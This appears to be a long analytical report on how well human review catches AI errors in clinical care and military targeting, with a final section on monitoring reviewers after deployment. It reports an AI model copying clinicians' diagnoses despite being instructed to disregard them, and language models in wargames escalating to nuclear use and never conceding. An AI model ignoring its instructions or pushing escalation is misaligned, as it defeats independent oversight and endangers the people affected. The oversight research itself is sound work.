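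Participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, when guessing at random would have scored 50%. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said they had noticed. Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, although it had just been wrong ten times in a row.

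Participants did worse than the AI even while it was working, scoring about 81% in the first block, compared with the AI's 90%. By the formula for accuracy after review, they must have rejected between about 10% (if everyone missed the AI's single error) and 21% (if everyone caught it) of the AI's correct answers. This false override rate is too high for reviewing an AI that is right nine times out of ten.

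In the later blocks, participants did better than the failing AI, so they were catching some of its errors. But they did worse than people classifying the recordings unaided, because the AI's answers led them away from correct ones. The unaided comparison comes from the group that answered first, which recorded its own classifications before seeing the AI's. The accuracy of those classifications stayed roughly steady throughout.

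That group's confidence in its initial answers nevertheless fell. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that when participants disagreed with an AI they believed to be 96% accurate, they doubted themselves instead of the AI. If so, a hospital that tells its doctors an AI has a high accuracy rate may make the AI's faults harder to catch.

Cognitive forcing, which required participants to answer before seeing the AI's answer, gave no overall benefit. In the last block, the group that answered first scored 52%, against 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first. This 12.5-point gap is weak evidence that forcing did harm. It could easily be due to chance, because with 24 people in each group and scores this varied, the standard error of the difference is about seven points. The experiment does undermine the assumption that writing down an opinion is enough to make a doctor stand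 by it.

These results call for caution. More than a third of the participants had not yet qualified, few were cardiologists, and on average they rated their skill at listening to hearts as middling. They had no patient to examine and no other tests. The AI always got worse in the same order, so tiredness or practice could have contributed. The mismatched display in the last block makes it hard to say what caused the results there, although people's unaided accuracy did not drop noticeably when they saw the same mismatch. It is also unusual for an AI to be wrong every time. A software error that swapped its two labels could cause this, but most faults would be partial and probably harder to spot.

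*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), published in *PLOS Digital Health* in July, used two online experiments to test whether doctors do better when they can see what happens to their patients. The doctors decided whether to give an invented drug to each of 60 invented patients and learned at once whether the patient had recovered. An AI had labelled half the patients "highly sensitive" to the drug and half "lowly sensitive", but the labels were meaningless because both groups responded identically.

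In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 doctors, 70% recovered either way, so the drug had no effect. At the end, the doctors rated how effective the drug was for each group, from 0 to 100.

| Experiment and AI label | Patients given the drug | Doctors' average rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug, "highly sensitive" | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
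| Working drug, "lowly sensitive" | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug, "highly sensitive" | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Useless drug, "lowly sensitive" | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

The doctors acted as if the labels were real and ended up believing that the evidence supported them. This was partly because following the labels left them with lopsided evidence, which is the selective labels problem again. With the working drug, the average doctor left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to learn how many would have recovered anyway. With about 13 untreated "lowly sensitive" patients for comparison, the average rating for that group was almost exactly right.

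But it can't be the whole explanation. When the drug was useless, doctors left about 19 of the 30 "lowly sensitive" patients untreated, and they still thought the drug was fairly effective even though most of those untreated patients recovered.

I don't think AI explains all of this, and neither experiment had a group of doctors who saw no labels. Vinas and colleagues had already found the same pattern among members of the public, using labels not explicitly attributed to an AI. The doctors' attitudes to AI also made no significant difference, so they may simply share a general tendency to believe labels. The participants were recruited online and said they were doctors. They had no medical history to consult and were not told whether anyone had validated the AI. Even so, the experiments suggest that hospitals should not count on doctors to discover a faulty system from experience.

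### Who should answer first

Both of those studies used bad advice. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues found that the order of answers has different effects when the AI is good. They adapted GPT-4, now an old model, to work through cases with a clinician. The clinician and the AI each gave an opinion, and the system could then show where they agreed and disagreed, and criticise both opinions.

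The 70 participants were US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. Each had an hour to work on up to six written cases based on real patients. The AI answered first in one group, while clinicians in the other first answered using ordinary resources such as medical databases and Google, then consulted the AI and could revise their answers. Physicians scored the diagnoses, the reasoning and the proposed next steps without knowing whose answers they were grading.

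Clinicians averaged 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when it gave its opinion second, compared with 75% for clinicians without AI. The AI alone averaged 87%. The difference between the two orders was not significant, but the trial was too small to reliably detect a difference of less than about ten points. The AI-first group scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points, on the final diagnosis and next steps, which would matter most to a patient.

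This is augmentation but not synergy, and AI may not account for all of the improvement. The 75% is the AI-second group's score on its own first answers, so the rise to 82% includes any gain from looking at the case a second time. No group took a second look without AI, so the trial can't separate out that gain. The AI also made some answers worse. Scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of the group's 146 cases but fell in 12.

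The workflow seems to have mattered. In an earlier trial with the same cases, an unmodified model did not significantly improve physicians' scores, though it scored very well on its own. But the clinicians' opinions do little to show which workflow is best, since at least 95% in each group said they would use the tool in their daily work.

The most useful finding for a hospital is that the AI often copied the clinician's diagnoses when it could see them, even though it was instructed to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, its answer included all of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it went second and 3% of the time when it went first. A copied second opinion adds very little, so a clinic that wants doctors to write down their view before seeing the AI's should keep that view out of the AI's input until the AI has finished. This is easy to build and wouldn't change what the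 doctor does.

*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) explains that a doctor and an AI can correct each other only if they tend to make different mistakes, which depends on the task, the patients, the version of the model and the workflow. The paper cites a comparison of physicians and language models on 2,133 written cases, in which physicians' errors differed more from models' errors than the models' errors differed from one another. This is a good reason to keep a doctor as the second check rather than add another model. It is also a reason for a hospital to measure how much doctors' and the AI's errors overlap on its own cases before it starts using the system.

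*Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarises a 2025 meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues of 52 studies of clinicians working with AI. AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but the combination outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected, which agrees with the wider meta-analyses of people and AI. Clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case to the other.

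That result does not necessarily count against making doctors answer first, because a hand-off differs from a forced first opinion. In a hand-off, a doctor may receive finished work and only approve it. Assessing the patient first and then comparing conclusions with the AI's is closer to what Liu and colleagues found to work.

### Comparing the doctor with the AI

Some of the most striking results come from studies in which doctors and AI do not work together. In October 2026, *Science* published one by Microsoft on MAI-DxO, a system that directs language models through a diagnosis step by step. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced the results.

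The test began as a benchmark described in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025). The benchmark turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive exercises. The doctor or the AI asks questions, orders tests and decides when to commit to a diagnosis, while a separate language model holds the case file and releases information on request. This is much closer to real diagnosis than reading a written case that gives all the facts at once.

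MAI-DxO reached the right diagnosis in 83% of these cases, compared with 36% for generalist physicians using textbooks and online references. On a set of more typical emergency department cases, it scored 80% and the physicians 47%. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that physicians without references scored 22% on the hard cases. The AI's score was therefore almost four times that of physicians without references, but a little over twice that of physicians who could look things up, as they would at work.

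The study did not test physicians working with the system, so it doesn't show whether a doctor's review would raise or lower the 83%. A perfect combination of the two would score between 83%, if the physicians solved only cases that the AI also solved, and 100%, if they solved every case it missed. Where it fell in that range would depend on how much their errors overlap, which can't be determined from the two average scores.

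The comparison was with individual generalists. As EconoTimes points out, it included no specialist teams, though a patient with a baffling illness would usually see specialists. The 36% figure is therefore a poor estimate of what a hospital achieves, though it may be a fair one for a town with one doctor.

The simulation also leaves out much of what makes review hard. No patient forgets a medicine or is too embarrassed to mention a symptom. The doctor can't notice that someone looks much sicker than the notes suggest. Nobody treats the patient, so a diagnosis that would lead to harmful treatment counts as no worse than a harmless mistake. The hard cases all involve unusual illnesses, so they don't measure how often the system would suspect a rare disease in a person with a cold. The emergency cases reduce only that last problem.

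Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. The study would use real patients instead of simulated ones and could show how much the AI's errors overlap with the physicians'. As described, however, it would not test physicians working with the AI.

### Trials in ordinary care

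The best evidence from actual patient care comes from breast screening. Sweden's MASAI trial randomised about 106,000 women who attended screening in 2021 and 2022. Normally, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images.

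Radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the standard group, and did 44% fewer readings in the AI group. False alarms were almost equally common, at 1.5% and 1.4%. These results, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025, did not establish whether some of the extra cancers were slow-growing ones that would never have harmed anyone, or whether removing the second reader had let dangerous ones through.

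The trial's final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, largely answered this question. The trial counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, often because screening missed them or because they grow fast. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. The difference could be due to chance, but the results ruled out the AI group doing worse by more than the trial's own margin. The interval cancer rate is a much better measure than accuracy on a test set, though it does not measure deaths.

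MASAI shows that an AI can take over part of a human job without any measured loss to patients. For most women, the software replaced the second reader and supported the first. The trial had no group in which the AI read alone, so it can't show whether the remaining radiologist was necessary. It also can't separate the benefit of sending high-risk images to two readers from the benefit of the software's marks on the images.

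In the British TRICORDER trial, clinicians could choose whether to use an AI stethoscope. Researchers at Imperial College London randomly assigned 96 of 205 general practices to receive the device, which records heart sounds and electrical signals and uses AI to look for heart failure, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm) and valve disease. They then compared all the patients in both groups of practices, whether or not anyone had used the device on them. This method, called intention to treat, estimates the effect of a health service supplying the stethoscopes.

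The main result of that comparison was that practices with the stethoscope did not diagnose significantly more heart failure. About 70% of those practices had stopped using it or rarely used it. But patients examined with it were more than twice as likely as similar patients elsewhere to be diagnosed with heart failure, and nearly twice as likely to be diagnosed with valve disease.

Doctors chose which patients to examine with the stethoscope, and they probably chose people who already seemed to have heart trouble. Matching those patients with others on age and medical history can't remove that difference entirely, so the comparison isn't enough to conclude that the stethoscope works and that the problem is doctors not using it. About two thirds of the people the device flagged for heart failure turned out not to have it after further tests, so a busy GP may have had sensible reasons for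 not using it.

Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, tested a language model in live care. Its tool, AI Consult, checks the notes in the background as a clinician writes up a visit. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow if it has a suggestion and red for a possible safety issue, which the clinician must look at before going on. The clinician still makes the decision (Kim, 2026, *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*).

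A study that Penda published with OpenAI in 2025 compared clinicians who had the tool with clinicians who did not, across nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics. Physicians who reviewed a random sample of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. Its red warnings did not work by themselves, but clinicians heeded many more of them after Penda had colleagues promote the tool and gave clinicians feedback on how they used it. Similar efforts might have helped the British practices.

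In the group with AI, 3.8% of patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the group without it, and the difference was not significant. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway, so a real benefit would be hard to detect. The reviewers worked from the notes, so the reduction in errors may reflect better notes more than better care. OpenAI also supplied the model, so it had an interest in the result. Kim covers a newer study that evaluates whether patients benefited, and a hospital should give that question more weight than the reduction in errors.

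### Why the results differ

The trials provide fairly consistent evidence that a good AI improves clinicians' decisions, but little evidence that a clinician's review improves a good AI's decisions. In the heart-sound experiment, the AI alone scored highest while it was working. It also scored highest in the trial of the two workflows, though that difference could be due to chance. None of the three trials in ordinary care measured the AI alone, so they can't show whether a clinician's review improved its decisions.

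The heart-sound study and MASAI give different pictures of how well clinicians cope with the AI's mistakes. The heart-sound participants abandoned correct answers in favor of a broken AI's, while the Swedish radiologists worked safely with one reader fewer. But the Swedish software kept working, so MASAI provides little evidence of what those radiologists would have done if it had begun to fail. The radiologists were also specialists who looked at the evidence themselves, and the software gave them a score and some marks rather than a verdict to accept or reject. The heart-sound participants had modest skill and received a one-word answer from a machine they believed was almost always right.

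Experience may also explain why making people answer first helped in the experiment on photographs of meals but not with heart sounds. Answering first helps only if people trust their answer enough to keep it, and they may feel surer about what is on a plate than about a faint murmur.

The most important difference for the clinic is whether the doctor or the AI does the checking. In Nairobi, the clinician saw the patient and made a decision, and the AI checked it for mistakes. A wrong warning took her a few seconds to dismiss, and she had information about the patient that the AI lacked. The prescribing agent instead drafts the prescription, and the doctor looks for mistakes in a case she may barely know. Success in Nairobi is therefore weak evidence that having doctors approve AI drafts would work.

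The clinic could compare the two arrangements in a trial. Half its doctors would review prescriptions drafted by the agent, and the other half would write prescriptions for the agent to check. Actors would play the patients, and the agent would be wrong in some of the cases. If the second group made fewer dangerous errors with blood thinners, the clinic could use that arrangement for those drugs and keep having the agent draft prescriptions for hay fever tablets.

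## Tests and case records from military and intelligence use

Secrecy, enemies who adapt and uncertainty about who was hit would make it hard for a headquarters to run the clinic's trial on its own targeting agent. The most serious decisions are also the rarest. League and Dawson (2026) point out in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that nobody has fought a nuclear war, so there is no data on how leaders would decide in one.

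Many decisions have no agreed right answer, even afterwards. Two experienced officers can know the same facts about a column of trucks and still disagree about whether to strike it. The public evidence therefore comes mostly from studies of students and volunteers, and from exercises and accidents.

### Identifying aircraft with an AI's advice

Identifying an aircraft has a right answer, which makes it a good task for an experiment. Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults on it in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), which was published in a journal in 2024. Participants learned to tell their own side's aircraft from the enemy's by features such as the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft.

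In about eight of every nine rounds, an adviser then suggested an answer, and participants could change theirs. The researchers randomly varied whether they described the adviser as an AI or a human analyst, whether it had undergone extensive testing or was still in testing, and whether its suggestion was right.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their knowledge. If so, a one-hour introduction to AI might make an officer more willing to follow an agent's bad advice. But the study compared people whose knowledge and experience already differed and didn't train anyone,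 so it can't show what effect a course would have.

The rate also counts every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so it measures willingness to follow advice rather than automation bias. Participants got only about 53% of the practice rounds right, compared with 50% for guessing. It is sensible for someone who can barely do a task to follow an extensively tested adviser.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the original sample who had attended university and were 25 or younger. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, against 52% for the civilians. When the AI was wrong in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice, the cadets switched to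 its answer an estimated 8.3% of the time and the civilians 18.2%. The cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two.

Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain the difference but say they can't prove it. The difference remained after they adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and background in AI. However, West Point selects its students, and the civilians took part in 2022, when far fewer people had used a chatbot.

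The paper's figure for under-reliance is less convincing. Both groups reportedly failed to follow correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would make under-reliance much more common than automation bias. But the AI should have been right in only about half of the trials, so people would have had to reject roughly nine in ten of its correct suggestions. The figure probably includes trials in which people already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change.

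Trainee officers in Australia seem to have largely ignored AI labels when deciding whether to shoot. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports a 2024 experiment in which 81 trainees played the gunner of a remote weapon. Each watched twelve clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared near friendly soldiers, and decided whether to shoot. Their orders were to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips carried labels like those from object-recognition software, and some of these labels were wrong. Neither right nor wrong labels significantly changed how often participants decided correctly.

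This is only partly reassuring, because the labels also failed to help where trainees needed help. In one set of clips, trainees were much more likely to decide wrongly when the stranger held a camera than when the stranger held a rifle, meaning they shot people who posed no threat. The researchers had warned them that labels could be wrong, and a study of 81 people could easily miss a moderate effect. The trainees could also see the stranger for themselves, unlike an officer looking at a marker on a map.

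Both studies used students. Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating theirs with non-commissioned officers and with officers later in their careers. Intelligence analysts would need a different experiment, because they weigh draft assessments against their sources rather than identify aircraft in ten seconds.

### The Air Force's planning experiments

Serving personnel take part in the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of battle management experiments that began in April 2025. In the first, military operators, companies and the Air Force's own programmers worked together in Las Vegas for two weeks to build software, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*.

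In the second, the software proposed courses of action. Air University's *Air Force Experiments with AI Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that two companies' systems each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, with accuracy "on par" with people's. That is about 300 solutions per problem. An officer who spent one minute on each solution would need more than 100 hours to review one system's output from that hour. Someone or something therefore has to pick the few that a commander sees, and that selection needs oversight too.

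Breaking Defense reports that Major General Robert Claude told reporters the software was about 400 times faster than human staff, but that people would still have to check whether its plans were viable. Not all of the plans would have worked. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts his caution with an Air Force press release, in which a colonel said the experiment had "proved" that human-machine teaming was no longer theoretical. Air University mentions one case in which 70% of the recommendations were valid, a rate at which 1,800 of 6,000 plans would be invalid. A single change to the algorithm would have raised the valid share to over 90%.

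In the third experiment, in September 2025, the best AI system produced plans in under a minute, and 97% were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and only 48% of their plans met the same standard, according to the Air Force Test Center's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. But the 97% is for the best of several tools, and Air Force training doesn't usually cover that kind of scenario, as Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) points out. The planners might have done much better on a familiar problem, although they would also face unfamiliar ones in a war.

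These figures compare software alone with people alone, so they can't show whether a planner's review would raise or lower the 97%. By the formula for accuracy after review, a planner who repaired half of the bad plans would still lower overall accuracy by spoiling more than about 1.5% of the good ones. "Viable" also covers only part of what a commander needs to know. The Air Force says the software considered risk, fuel, time, the mix of forces and routes, but a plan can get all of these right and still send aircraft to the wrong building.

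One published result describes people working with the software. In its summary of a DASH experiment, the Royal Australian Air Force says AI let people deal with twice as many problems and produce three times as many solutions, with no drop in quality. By this account, the software augmented people's work, at least in quantity, but the result doesn't show how many of the software's errors they caught.

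### Language models in wargames

Decisions about whether to escalate a war are harder to score. Researchers study them with written scenarios and with wargames, in which players act for governments or commanders in an invented crisis.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models 151 scenarios written by international relations experts. They varied the country and the wording, and gave each version to each model five times. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of responses, and nearly all of these were threats. Seven of the eight models did so most often when advising North Korea. The researchers don't try to judge which answers are right. They compared the models only with one another, so the results don't show whether the models recommend these actions more often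 than human advisers would.

The variation in the model's advice is the more useful finding for anyone overseeing such a system. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, although only the order of the options changed. A staff officer who asks once and gets advice not to escalate won't know that a second run might have produced a recommendation to make a threat. Asking five times takes little effort and would show the commander how stable the advice is, though consistent advice can also be wrong.

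Studies with human players have had mixed results on whether models are more aggressive than people. In November 2025, fifteen NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives played against ChatGPT, which took the part of Russia in a crisis over a drilling platform near Svalbard. Wolfe (2026) reports in *Playing the Adversary* that the attachés and outside experts on Russia recognised ChatGPT's mix of legal claims, economic pressure and deniable operations. But the experts found it more measured than the real Russian leadership, and it never made a direct nuclear threat. The prompt penalised escalation, so this restraint may have come more from the instructions than from the model. Officers who rehearsed only against such an opponent could be unprepared for a reckless one.

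*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) compared six models with groups of students at US universities in four simulated crises. The models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second. The students weren't experts, so a model that disagreed with them wasn't necessarily wrong. But the drop suggests that sensible advice from a model at the start of a crisis is weak evidence that its advice will still be sensible a day later.

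The largest of these comparisons with experts is an older study, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024). In it, 214 national security experts played a crisis near the Taiwan Strait in 48 teams, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then simulated such teams. The models matched the experts on about half of the 21 possible actions and were sometimes more aggressive on the rest. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference. By contrast, *Artificial Instinct* (National Security Institute, 2024) describes a Taiwan game from December 2023 in which the human team was at times aggressive and the AI's recommendations were more defensive. All these models are now out of date.

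Much of the alarm about escalation comes from games in which models play each other. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% to 86% of its games, and none made a concession, even when losing. One of the models, GPT-5.2, used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

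League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, ran a similar crisis game and found that the models avoided war until one side was ordered to settle the dispute on its own terms. That game turned nuclear. They suspect that the objectives set for a game cause escalation. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, instead blame the models' training material, because writing on nuclear strategy covers threats much more than backing down.

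League and Dawson ran only a few games and also let the models write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, so they can't tell which explanation is right. Until someone can, a headquarters should treat the wording of an agent's objective as a decision that needs review, because "resolve the dispute" and "resolve the dispute on our terms" may produce very different plans.

### Playing a leader and advising one

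In most of these games, the model decides and the game carries out its decision. When a model advises instead, a person can ignore its recommendation, ask for another option or notice that it rests on a mistake. A model that launches missiles when it plays a president might list the same strike last of five options when it advises one, and the president might reject it at once.

The games could also underestimate the danger. A model that seems restrained as a player might, as an adviser, present a doubtful report as certain and push a cautious leader into a strike. Neither result would show up in a game without a human leader. Panda and Reddie similarly argue that games between models provide data about models, not about how people behave in a crisis.

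The models in Jensen and colleagues' study gave recommendations, but nobody had to act on them. League and Dawson argue that researchers should study both an AI's answers and how far a team of people and AI adopts them. A direct test would have officials play through the same crisis without AI, with a model's actual advice, and with advice the researchers had made more or less aggressive, to see how far their decisions followed the advice.

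### The Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

On 3 July 1988, the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew was fighting Iranian gunboats and mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. The Navy's inquiry found that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian transponder code.

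Kahn and colleagues call this a case of algorithm aversion, their term for under-reliance, in which the crew rejected Aegis's correct identification of an airliner. The Navy's findings fit that description only loosely. Aegis supplied an altitude and a code, which people had to interpret in the middle of a battle. Operators reported that the aircraft was descending while its recorded altitude was rising.

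The crew fired despite having correct data and full authority to hold fire. The display was partly to blame. It showed altitude as a number, so an operator had to remember earlier readings to see a trend. The inquiry recommended looking at ways to show directly whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

Crews of the US Army's Patriot air-defence system made the opposite mistake during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing its two crew members, after the system classified the aircraft as an anti-radar missile. On 2 April, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid and continued because standard practice favoured the automatic settings.

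The British Ministry of Defence's 2004 summary of the Tornado investigation shows how little information the battery crew had. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The Tornado did not answer the electronic query that identifies friendly aircraft, probably because its own equipment had failed. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived, so the crew lacked a wider picture of what was flying nearby. This was barely a case of automation bias, because the crew had so little other evidence to ignore. They needed a working link to someone who knew the Tornado was returning to base.

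The Patriot also shows why even a very low error rate can be too high. In 2003, coalition aircraft vastly outnumbered Iraqi missiles. Suppose, using invented figures, that a system mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. Over 40,000 friendly flights, it raises four false alarms. If the enemy fires ten missiles in that time and the system detects them all, four of its 14 alarms are for friendly aircraft. A crew that knows only the one-in-10,000 error rate will trust each alarm far too much.

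### Reported targeting in Gaza and Iran

Much less is on record about current wars. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that an Israeli system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. By this account, officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was male, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. If this is accurate, the system had largely replaced the judgement of the officers who approved its output.

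The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by the *Washington Post*, think the claim that people had only seconds to decide was probably incorrect. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected how much confidence Israeli commanders required before a strike.

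That would change who was responsible for the errors without necessarily reducing them. If commanders accept targets at 90% confidence, about one in ten will be wrong, even if an analyst spends an hour confirming that each target meets the threshold. An investigator would then need to ask who set the threshold and how many wrongful deaths they expected from it. Only the military's own records could show how long the reviews took and how often they changed a decision.

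According to Kahn and colleagues, who draw on Bloomberg's reporting, US Central Command used the Maven Smart System in the 2026 war that the United States and Israel fought against Iran. The system got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, which helped US forces attack thousands of targets in a short time. The commanders still made the decisions, but the paper gives no figures for how long they considered each target or how many targets were wrong. Without those figures, outsiders cannot judge whether the review was meaningful.

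With Maven, 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff during the 2003 Iraq war. Much of the support staff's work was presumably routine, and automating it may well have removed some errors. But some of those staff may have been in a position to notice an old photograph or a wrong address. Before a force cuts such staff, it should find out which mistakes they catch.

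### What a sound test would contain

A headquarters can compare officers alone, the agent alone, and both together in an exercise where umpires know which positions are hostile. Without results from officers working alone, nobody can tell whether the agent helped, but planners may want to leave that group out because the force has already bought the agent.

The agent should produce proposals at wartime speed, for long enough that approval fatigue can set in. Testers should also cut or delay some communications partway through, to see whether officers notice that their information is out of date and hold fire. The Tornado's loss shows why communications failures belong in the main test rather than in a separate one for radio operators.

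An opposing team should know how the agent works and be free to exploit it with decoys, false radio traffic and civilian vehicles on military routes. Some deceptions should affect several sources at once. In the firefight that Ramos describes, all the sources agreed but were wrong, and an officer who has learned only to look for contradictions would miss such an error.

The test also needs seeded errors, here false targets that the umpires place among the agent's real proposals. Suppose officers catch half of them with the current screen and 80% with a new one. The test would need about 40 false targets per screen to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If one proposal in 20 is false, each screen would need at least 800 proposals. A larger share of false targets would shorten the test but make the officers more wary.

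The umpires should score the real threats that officers reject as well as the false targets they approve. They should also run some cases more than once, because language models' advice often changes between runs.

Tests like these are expensive, and the Pentagon is shrinking its operational test office, which is best placed to insist on them. The office oversees realistic testing of major weapons and reports to both Congress and the defense secretary. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff by roughly half, to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. The proposed cut to its funding would also take away two-thirds of its money, while the Senate committee's draft defense bill would give it more work.

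The Pentagon defends the staff cuts by arguing that the office duplicates work done elsewhere. The armed services do have their own test agencies, but a service that has spent years developing a weapon has an interest in seeing it pass. Kahn counts control over testing as an advantage for armed forces. To use that advantage, they need testers who work outside the programme and have enough staff to run an opposing team for days, rather than just stage an afternoon's demonstration.

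## Checking the review in use and loosening it in stages

A review that passes its tests can still fail six months later, because the agent has changed, the patients have changed or the doctors have stopped reading closely. Few hospitals seem ready to notice. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a literature review of 12 studies of clinical AI in use. Nearly all the projects involved clinicians in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch. Yesil calls such monitoring "entirely absent", which goes too far, since a study about a launch may leave out what the hospital did next.

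Evans (2026) points out that the many guidelines and frameworks for developing and evaluating decision-support software have limitations in how they cover clinicians' involvement. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* reports that 58.1% of US hospitals in a national sample did some monitoring after introducing AI in 2024, but most of those that did had no continuous check for drift, a change in accuracy as conditions change. In *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps*, a study of two deployments in Britain's National Health Service, monitoring plans and rules for stopping were among the less complete preparations when the systems went live.

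Checks during use are even more important because regulators clear most AI devices without evidence of how they affect patients. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device the FDA had cleared by 5 December 2025. Only three of the 1,357 had a study of outcomes such as death, illness or readmission.

### Signals from ordinary work

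The easiest signal to collect is the override rate, the share of the agent's outputs that reviewers change or reject. A sudden change in the rate is worth investigating, but its level means very little. Suppose the clinic's doctors override 5% of drafts. The agent may be wrong 5% of the time and the doctors catch every error, or it may be wrong 15% of the time and they catch a third. The agent may even be right every time, and the doctors are spoiling good drafts. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports on a *JAMA* essay that cites evidence that people, and experts most of all, tend to override algorithms even after learning that the algorithm is more accurate.

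A falling rate of disagreement between reviewers and the system is just as ambiguous. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026), which draws on 350,000 conversations between patients and an AI coach, treats growing agreement between automated and human evaluation as one sign that a system is learning from its reviewers. That is reasonable if the system has changed, but if it hasn't, the reviewers may have started to defer to it.

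The clinic can learn more from the override rate by assigning drafts to doctors at random. Each doctor then sees a similar mix, so if nine of them override between 4% and 8% and the tenth overrides 0.3%, differences in their cases are unlikely to explain the gap. Someone should then check the tenth doctor's approvals, since that doctor may be careless, or the other nine may be overriding good drafts and making them worse.

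Review times are more useful when the clinic compares them with the difficulty of each case. A doctor who spends 15 seconds on a hay fever tablet and two minutes on a blood thinner is probably reading the drafts, but one who spends 12 seconds on each probably isn't, at least when the blood thinner comes with four pages of notes. The clinic should judge difficulty by facts such as the number of medicines and the patient's kidney function. It shouldn't use the agent's own confidence score, because a case that the agent has misread as easy would seem to need only a quick review. Times can also mislead when a doctor answers the phone with a draft open and appears to have studied it for six minutes, or when a doctor saw the patient yesterday and needs hardly any time.

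Requests for more information show whether reviewers look beyond the draft. They are most revealing when the agent has reported a gap, such as having no outside pharmacy records. If doctors phoned the patient in 30% of those cases in March and 4% in September, they have probably stopped taking the warning seriously. But they may instead have learned that patients rarely answer, or the receptionist may have started asking patients for the missing information at the desk, where no software records it.

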